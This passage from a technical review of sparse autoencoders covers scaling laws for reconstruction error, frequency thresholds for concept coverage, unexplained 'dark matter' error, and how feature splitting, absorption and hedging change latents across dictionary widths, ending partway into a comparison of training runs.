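In the simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The best SAE has one latent for each of the $n$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. This is the familiar power law, and it arises because each extra latent captures a slightly rarer feature.

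Some features may need more than one dimension, for example a cyclic concept that the subject model represents as a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. They trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to dozens, with each latent covering a shorter arc. An SAE may therefore reduce its loss more by dividing a common circle more finely than by capturing a rare feature.

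The outcome depends on how quickly extra latents stop helping. Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as $m^{-\beta}$:

- If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width, and total loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.
- If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and total loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

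With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an SAE 100 times wider would capture only about 25 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and each of the others needed just one latent. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

Total loss follows a power law whether the extra latents of a wide SAE find new features or go to features it already represents, so a straight line on a logarithmic plot can't distinguish the two cases. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs, though their evidence mostly points towards the harmless one, where the latents find new features. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. But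 real features probably vary in strength as well as direction. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary too, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from more.

They also looked for signs of crowding in the Gemma Scope SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Latents that divide up the same small manifold should have nearly parallel decoder directions, but few latents in these SAEs did. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with an extremely close neighbour, but in the SAE they examined further, the neighbours were all dead. A vision model had a larger share of close pairs, which might simply be duplicates.

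Michaud and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of latents fell with rank as a power law with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57, which they take to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their model, however, the exponent for frequency is $1+\alpha$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which the derivation doesn't allow. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable guide to feature frequencies, as they acknowledge, because feature absorption changes when a latent fires. The model leaves out absorption and assumes that features occupy orthogonal subspaces.

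### Later fits

The 2024 scaling laws came from a single layer of each subject model, and the GPT-4 fits used a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Later work supports the general shape of the curves but not one universal set of coefficients.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found power laws, using TopK SAEs trained on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of scientific papers, with one vector per abstract instead of one per token. The error fell as a power of width, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.18, and the exponent rose with $k$, as in OpenAI's joint law. The error also fell as a power of compute, with exponents between 0.11 and 0.16. The widths ranged only from two to nine times the embedding dimension, and the fits had no floor. These fits confirm that error falls smoothly over a small range, but can't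 show whether the curve flattens at larger widths.

Gao and colleagues had already found that early layers of GPT-2 small were easier to reconstruct but took more tokens to converge. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied differences between layers much more systematically, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fitted OpenAI's form of the law at each layer and found that the exponent for width varied between layers. The geometry of the activations predicted the exponent better than depth did. A law fitted at one layer therefore can't safely predict the error at another, even in the same model. It also can't be carried over to a larger language model, because the coefficients depend on the subject model too.

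At most layers, Zaher and colleagues could compare only two widths. A power law without a floor can always pass through two points, so these fits measure how steep the curve is but can't test its shape. They could estimate a floor only at a handful of layers with three or more widths. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds to separate the effects of geometry. A manifold's dimension affected how fast the error fell with width, and its curvature affected how much error remained at the largest width. This is consistent with the idea that an SAE's straight decoder directions can't follow a curved surface exactly, but the error at the largest width tested is only a proxy for the true floor.

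The most recent fit, Koriagin and colleagues' 2026 law for repeated data on Llama-3.1-8B, also needs a limit on reconstruction. Its estimated ceiling for explained variance is 0.760, which corresponds to an error floor of 0.24. The best SAE in the fitted runs reached 0.7197, so this floor, like OpenAI's, lies beyond the fitted data.

Reconstruction error doesn't always fall with width. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports test errors for SAEs on the features of two vision models. Error fell steadily with width on COCO, a varied collection of images. On CUB, a narrower dataset of bird photographs, it rose with width for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The wider SAEs may have fitted peculiarities of the training images that new images didn't share. None of the power laws above would predict this rise, because in all of them error falls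 or stays level as width increases.

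## Which features does a small dictionary miss?

Reconstruction error measures how much of the activations an SAE fails to reproduce, but not which features the SAE leaves out. In Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the missing features were mostly rare ones. Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept had to be before an SAE of a given width was likely to have a latent for it, which gives a rough rule for what a small dictionary can contain.

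### The coverage study on Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers gave Claude a prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. They asked Claude to explain what each latent responded to. A human rater then read the explanations and counted the concept as present if one of them named it, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent fired on. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would have failed, but one that used "especially" instead would have barely passed.

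The researchers tested all three SAEs (1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents) on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express and that vary widely in frequency. To estimate the frequencies, they searched text similar to the SAEs' training data for each word with a space on either side. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

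Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those it mentioned rarely or never did not. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $n_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of alive latents. The SAE with 34 million latents had only about 12 million alive, so its threshold was about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs approximately overlapped. The shared curve was S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so the threshold is gradual. Some concepts just below it had a latent and some just above it did not.

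Even the widest SAE had large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The method could have missed a latent for the concept if it ranked sixth or lower in activity, or if it fired only earlier in the prompt. Counting names probably also underestimates how often a feature occurs, because many country latents in the same SAEs also fired on descriptions of the country. The test concepts were all concrete things with one-word names. Searching for a word can't measure how often sarcasm or deception occurs, so the threshold for abstract features could be quite different.

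### Applying the rule to a small SAE

A typical small SAE has 16,384 latents. If all of them are alive, a concept that occurs about once every 16,000 tokens has a 50% chance of having its own latent. Such a concept would appear about eight times in a 130,000-token novel.

To represent a concept that occurs once per million tokens, an SAE would need about a million alive latents, 61 times as many. For a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, it would need about a billion, more than 60 times the number alive in OpenAI's largest SAE on GPT-4. A training run of 500 million tokens would more likely than not contain no example of the rarer concept, so extra width alone wouldn't help.

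These figures for small SAEs are an extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues tested SAEs with 1 million to 12 million alive latents on one layer of one model. The narrowest was 64 times as wide as the small SAE in this example.

The extrapolation depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common features to rare ones. Suppose that an SAE with $n$ alive latents learns the $n$ most common features, as in the simplest version of the model by Michaud and colleagues. The threshold is then the frequency of the $n$-th most common feature. Under Zipf's law, which is common in language, that frequency is proportional to $1/n$, which would produce the rule. Templeton and colleagues mention this explanation but call it speculative. If frequency instead fell as $n^{-1.5}$, as in one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, extrapolating from the million-latent SAE would put the threshold for 16,384 latents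 at about one in 2,000 tokens. The small SAE would then miss concepts up to eight times as common as the simple rule suggests.

It's also unclear whether SAEs miss rare concepts because those concepts are rare in Claude's training data or in the SAE's. Anthropic trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Claude might represent a rare concept weakly, which would make it hard for any SAE to find. Or the SAE might have seen too few examples, in which case training it on text where the concept is more common could help. *How can a small budget support a wider claim?* discusses SAEs trained on a single domain, which rely on the second possibility.

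Some later work tests the recovery of rare features on artificial activations, where the experimenters know every feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes, much like the rule, that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 features on a list of 16,384. Other results suggest that an SAE can miss rare features even when it has a latent for every feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs with 3,200 latents trained on activations built from exactly 3,200 features. When the features differed in frequency, every architecture captured only the most common ones. This task may be harder than learning features from a real language model, because the activations had only 100 dimensions, and 3,200 random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in several thousand.

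The training procedure also affects which features an SAE misses. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares training methods on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, using SAEs with 16,384 latents. Changes that prevent dead latents substantially improved the standard SAEs, including their recovery of rare features. The paper's own method, BeFOND, recovered more features in every frequency band. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the methods had different sparsity targets and the results by frequency come from a single seed. But if SAEs of equal width can differ this much in which rare features they recover, width alone can't determine the threshold.

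### Why a missing latent is weak evidence

A subject model may represent a concept even if researchers find no latent for it in a small SAE. Claude could name all the London boroughs, yet researchers could find no latent for about 40% of them, even in an SAE two thousand times as wide as a typical small one.

A small dictionary can also miss whole topics. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the SAEs with 4 million and 34 million latents. They found no corresponding group near the bridge latent in the million-latent SAE, and none of that SAE's latents nearest to the earthquake group seemed related. Someone with only the million-latent SAE might have wrongly concluded that Claude had no representation of earthquakes near its representation of the bridge.

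Failing to find a latent for a concept is more informative when the concept is common. If a concept occurs once in 500 tokens and an SAE with 16,384 latents has no latent for it, rarity is an unlikely explanation. If a concept occurs once per million tokens, we would expect to find no latent whether or not the subject model represents it.

The SAE's training text can also cause gaps unrelated to the subject model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that SAEs can't reliably recover concepts that are absent or extremely rare in the training activations. When the text covers several languages, imbalances between scripts and between ways of splitting words into tokens make this worse. The survey also notes that one SAE architecture may look better than another only because its training data covered the test concepts better.

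Several latents together may specify a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent with one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. The reconstruction would then contain the information without a single latent for the city. A missing latent is therefore even weaker evidence that the subject model lacks the concept.

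A small dictionary may therefore also retain more information than a list of its latents suggests. A few thousand general latents can form an enormous number of combinations, so a small SAE may still represent some concepts below the frequency threshold. But to detect or change one concept, a researcher has to find the right combination, and changing either latent in the New York example would affect many other places.

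*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs learn both new latents, for concepts that smaller SAEs miss, and finer versions of latents that the smaller SAEs already had.

### The cost of finding every feature

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even at the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all of them, at every layer, would take much more compute than training Claude had taken. These were judgements, since they had no estimate of how many features there were. They also doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

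A rough calculation for Llama-3.1-8B makes the claim plausible. Training an SAE takes about $12nd$ operations per token. Training a language model takes about $6P$, three times as much as running it. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{P}{2d}$$

which is about 980,000 latents for this model. An SAE of that width at a single layer therefore needs as much arithmetic per token as training the whole language model, although it would normally see far fewer tokens.

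By the frequency rule, an SAE needs about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including concepts that occur once per billion tokens. Training an SAE of that size would take about a thousand times as much arithmetic per token as training Llama-3.1-8B. If it needed the same 2,500 tokens per latent as OpenAI's largest run on GPT-4, training it would take as much compute as training the language model on about 2,600 trillion tokens. Software that skips inactive latents might reduce this by up to a factor of six, but the calculation covers only one of the model's 32 layers.

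Better training would help, but it would not be enough on its own. Keeping every latent in Anthropic's widest SAE alive would have nearly tripled the number of working latents for the same compute. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms, and suggested splitting the dictionary into parts so that only some of them run on each token, or using gradients from the model being studied to learn rare features from less data.

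A complete dictionary is therefore not a realistic goal for a small experiment. If a conclusion depends on having found every relevant latent, training an SAE ten or a hundred times as wide probably won't be enough to support it.

### Error that extra width may not remove

Wider SAEs should gradually remove the reconstruction error that comes from missing features. The fitted scaling laws have a floor, though, which suggests that some of the error has another source. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tries to separate the two sources. "Dark matter" is the paper's term for the variance in the activations that SAEs leave unexplained.

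They used the published Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the Llama Scope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the SAE's error from the original activation $x$. This splits the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The split is informative because the two parts should have different causes. If an SAE reproduced some features perfectly and omitted the rest, its error would be the sum of the omitted features. A matrix can extract these from the activation when they are roughly orthogonal to the learned features. An SAE also misrepresents features it has learned, for example by giving a latent the wrong strength. These errors depend on the SAE's nonlinear encoder, so a matrix should predict them poorly.

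Engels and colleagues fitted the matrices on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This share was smaller in wider SAEs, as expected if wider SAEs miss fewer features.

The nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant as width increased at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, provided L0 stayed the same. Nearly all the improvement from extra width came from a reduction in the linear part. At four other layers, two in each model, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, but Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers, so the trend is less certain. Allowing more latents to fire on each token reduced the nonlinear error too.

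For one SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about the same size. If the nonlinear part stays constant, making this SAE wider at the same L0 could remove at most about half of its error. Engels and colleagues' extrapolation predicts a smaller reduction, because their fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear part. Some linear error would remain even in a very wide SAE, perhaps because the activations include a dense component that no sparse dictionary can capture.

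They also trained a new SAE on each part of this SAE's error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are small but fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features left for an SAE to learn. Nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction inside Gemma 2 9B, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

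The interpretation of the two parts is less secure than the measurements. To check it, Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations whose features they knew, and added controlled amounts of noise. The size of the nonlinear part closely followed the amount of noise they added to the SAE's output, as their account predicts. But when they built activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. They argue that random directions imitate a language model's features poorly. Still, the method works only if the features have a suitable structure, and nobody knows the true features of a real model.

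Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder of the SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with a slower search for which latents should fire and how strongly, while keeping the trained decoder directions. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. SAEs on earlier parts of the network could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so a little of it may come from computations that an SAE at a single location can't capture.

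Wide SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as narrow ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a narrow SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider SAE's error on that token well. The prediction became less accurate as the difference in width grew, but stayed good across the widths tested. Researchers with only a small SAE can therefore identify passages that a larger one at the same layer would probably still reconstruct badly, but not which rare features the larger one would add.

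## Do the features of a small dictionary survive in a larger one?

A wider SAE adds latents for rarer concepts, but it also changes many of the latents found in a narrower one. Some reappear almost unchanged, while many others split into more specific latents or stop firing on some of the examples they used to cover. A statement about a single latent can therefore be true at one width and false at another.

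### Feature splitting

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the SAE with 1 million latents, two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. The new latents had decoder directions close to the original's, but each stood for something more specific.

The number of alive latents also grew about elevenfold between the narrowest and the widest of these SAEs, so features about San Francisco made up roughly the same share of alive latents in both. One hand-picked example can't show whether this holds for other subjects.

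Splitting isn't necessarily a fault. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a weekday latent in a 768-latent SAE trained on GPT-2 small. An SAE with 49,152 latents had separate latents for the individual days, and the average of their directions was close to the direction of the smaller SAE's weekday latent. Either could be useful, depending on whether a researcher wants to study weekdays in general or Mondays.

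### Stitching two SAEs together

If a wider SAE both splits old latents and finds new features, researchers need a way to tell the two apart. Bussmann and Leask developed one called SAE stitching:

1. Train two SAEs of different widths at the same place in the same subject model.
2. For each latent in the wider SAE, find the latent in the narrower one with the most similar decoder direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
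3. Add the latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one, without retraining, and measure the reconstruction error again.
4. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE missed. If the error rises, the narrower SAE was already reconstructing that information, and the sum now contains it twice.

They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The table shows the effect of adding each of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE to the narrowest one.

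| Highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Bussmann and Leask use the term "novel" for the 657 latents in the first row. Adding all of them to the narrow SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. One novel latent fired on "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the narrow SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest" and "note".

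They call the latents in the second row reconstruction latents. These can't simply be added to the narrower SAE, but they can replace similar latents in it. Most of these swaps raised the error a little and lowered L0, so the finer latents mainly helped the wider SAE represent the same information with fewer active latents.

By this definition, 43% of the latents in the wider SAE were novel. Bussmann and Leask report about 35% for their SAEs in general. The share depends on the threshold of 0.7, which they chose by eye and call somewhat arbitrary. Regardless of the threshold, 59% of the latents in the table reduced the error.

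Some latents would count as novel even if the two SAEs had the same width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the follow-up paper, compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width and found that 6% of latents had no match with a similarity above 0.7. It also repeated the stitching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The same pattern appeared, but the dividing line was at a similarity of about 0.4. The method therefore works on a larger model, but the GPT-2 percentages don't apply to it.

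### Latents that combine simpler ones

Some reconstruction latents each closely matched several latents in the narrower SAE. Ordinary splitting can't explain this, because a split latent has a single parent. The paper's explanation is that the wider SAE had combined simpler latents.

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would activate two to represent a blue square. A wider SAE could use nine latents, one for each combination, and would activate only one. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

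To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

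When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents. This resemblance supports the idea that wide SAEs partly recombine the latents of narrow ones. However, the decomposition was far from complete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

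### The argument against a canonical width

The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Stitching shows that the narrower SAEs were incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that many latents in the wider ones weren't atomic. The paper concludes that probably no single width makes an SAE both complete and atomic, although many researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the true features of a model. It advises researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits their task.

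The evidence covers two small subject models and widths up to 98,304 latents, so dictionaries with tens of millions of latents could behave differently. It also doesn't show that language models lack canonical units, because the combined latents come from the sparsity pressure in SAE training and another method might avoid them. The authors are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Their tests on practical tasks support the same conclusion. They used single latents from SAEs of different widths to classify text, for example by language or the sentiment of a review. The best width varied between datasets, and wider SAEs weren't consistently better or worse.

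### Feature absorption

Split latents are usually easy to recognise, but absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks intact. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. They gave the model a few examples, asked for the first letter of another word, and recorded the activations on that word.

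One Gemma Scope SAE, with 16,384 latents at layer 3, had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's hits that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But the latent didn't fire on the word "short", where a latent for "short" fired instead.

The decoder direction of the "short" latent contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as in the main latent. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, so the "short" latent was representing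 the first letter in place of the main latent.

Sparsity explains why an SAE learns this. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Whenever $s$ is present, $g$ is too. The SAE can reconstruct "short" perfectly in two ways:

$$\underbrace{1\cdot g + 1\cdot s}_{\text{two latents, L1 penalty } 2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}}}_{\text{one latent, L1 penalty } 1.41}$$

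The second has the same error and a lower penalty, so training favours it. In a TopK SAE, it frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial activations with four features, using an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all the features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, even though the SAE had a latent for every feature.

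To measure absorption in a real SAE, they first trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly. They then found the latent or latents that best detect the letter, adding another latent to the set only if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Next they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these main latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if switching off one other latent had a much larger effect than switching off any of the rest, and if that latent's direction had some similarity to the probe's. The score is

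$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The absorption rate was higher in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,536 latents than in those with 16,384, and higher when fewer latents were active per token. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including those the researchers trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Making an SAE wider to capture rarer concepts can therefore make its general latents less reliable. The amount of training data also matters, as discussed in *How many training tokens are enough?*

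The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate. The metric leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed role, or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

A larger concern is that much of the evidence comes from spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the same first-letter task and the same threshold of 0.03. First letters are convenient because every word has one and nobody disputes the answer, but this test doesn't show how often a latent for something like deception has similar gaps.

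### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for the features in its data mixes correlated features into the same latent, a problem the paper calls hedging. Hedging weakens the case for choosing a narrow SAE to avoid absorption.

Their simplest experiment used two features and an SAE with a single latent. The second feature occurred only when the first did, in 20% of those cases. Ideally the latent would represent the first feature and ignore the second. Suppose instead that its decoder direction includes a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the second feature. If we keep the latent's strength fixed at 1, the expected squared error whenever the first feature occurs is

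$$0.8\,\varepsilon^2 + 0.2\,(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

The first term is the error from adding the second feature when it is absent, and the second term is the error that remains when it is present. The total is lowest at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the pure latent is never the best solution. In the experiment, where the SAE could also adjust its encoder, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

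The latent stayed pure when the two features were independent, but it contained a negative amount of the second feature when they were negatively correlated. A stronger sparsity penalty helped only when the features were weakly and positively correlated. It couldn't help when one feature never occurred without the other, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
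|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure towards sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Which features have latents | both | only one |
| Effect on the general latent | stops firing on some examples | includes part of another feature |
| Wider SAE | worse | better |

To measure hedging on a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy on the same tokens without adding latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The hedging score is the average change in the old directions along the new ones, minus the value for random directions.

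On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell as SAE width increased. It was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs, but still above zero at 65,536, the widest tested. Part of this fall may come from the measure, which adds 64 new latents whatever the SAE's width. That enlarges a 128-latent SAE by half but a 65,536-latent SAE by only a thousandth, so most old latents in the wide SAE may have had no related new latent.

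Researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and looked at which existing latent lost the most. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old one fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use for links to style sheets and other files. Before the change, a researcher would probably have described the old latent correctly from its examples, but its direction also contained something specific to style sheets.

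### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs are the main attempt to make a dictionary wider without losing its general latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors of all the nested dictionaries, from the smallest size $m_1$ to the full width $n$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2$$

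Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. (The full loss also has a term for dead latents.) Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" and a later one adds a latent for "short". If the "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short", the smallest dictionary loses that information because it can't use the later latent. Its error rises, so training no longer favours absorption.

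The researchers first looked at a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on those two names because each had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for each name, but its general latent for female words still fired on both.

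An SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B with nested dictionaries starting at 2,048, had an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. On average, it needed one latent to detect a first letter, while the ordinary SAE spread the information over three. Its decoder directions also overlapped less, which suggests that fewer of its latents combined separate features.

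Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As width increased, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, including tests of whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves other concepts undisturbed. Other designs often got worse. These results don't show whether the advantage continues at a million latents or more.

The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. Matryoshka SAEs are also more prone to hedging, because their smallest dictionary is in effect a very narrow SAE.

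Chanin and colleagues' work on hedging suggests a compromise between hedging and absorption. In a general latent's encoder, hedging adds a positive amount of the specific feature and absorption adds a negative amount, so the two can partly cancel. The researchers gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss and trained ten seeds for each setting. When each dictionary had about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, the SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three of the benchmarks, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights worked better on a fourth benchmark, which should measure much the same thing as one of those three, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also showed that one set of weights can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

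*a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release of trained SAEs, relies on the same cancellation. Its smallest dictionaries are narrower than those of Bussmann and colleagues, which makes the most frequent features easier to study but should also increase hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also doesn't ensure that the same latents appear in another run or at another sparsity level.

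Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes a much larger suite of SAEs, with up to about a million latents each, all trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss. It reports that the technique helps the SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

Even so, Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists four dictionary widths, from 16,000 to a million latents, and recommends one of the middle two for general use. For tracing circuits, Google DeepMind suggests that users may prefer 16,000 latents, because wider dictionaries give a richer analysis but can require a great deal of compute. This fits the argument that the right width depends on the task, even with Matryoshka training.

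### Which claims depend on the width?

The number of latents an SAE has for a topic is weak evidence of how many features the model itself has for it. Anthropic's SAEs don't establish whether Claude has one San Francisco feature or eleven, and a wider SAE might have produced thirty. For the same reason, a claim that a latent is a basic unit of the model's computation needs support from SAEs of more than one width.

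It is also risky to infer that a concept is absent because its latent didn't fire, which matters most for monitoring. A latent that appears to detect deception could miss particular kinds of deception because more specific latents have absorbed them. This risk is greatest in a wide SAE with a low L0. In a narrow SAE, the bigger worry is that adding the latent's direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour may also add parts of correlated features.

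Positive findings depend less on dictionary width. If a latent fires reliably on text about San Francisco, the activations contain information about San Francisco, even if a wider SAE would represent it differently. If switching the latent off also changes the model's answers in the expected way, the model probably uses that information.

Some latents survive an increase in width. In the GPT-2 experiments, the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents each had a latent for the word "with", and the decoder directions of these two latents had a similarity of 0.99. But a close match between decoder directions doesn't show that a latent has survived intact. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial example of absorption, the general latent kept a perfect decoder direction and only its encoder changed. A researcher using stitching would count such a latent as a match, so they also have to compare the tokens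 on which the two latents fire.

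## Would a second run find the same features?

A small budget usually covers only one seed. Training starts from random weights, so a second SAE of the same width, trained on the same activations, can learn different latents. In early comparisons on GPT-2 small, over 90% of latents reappeared in another run, but in later experiments with TopK SAEs on other models, fewer than half did.

### Matching the latents of two runs

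Reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes, so latent 17 in one run has no particular connection with latent 17 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair the latents before they can compare them. One-to-one matching gives every latent in one run its own partner in the other, so that the total cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every combination.

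Here is an invented example with three latents in each run:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

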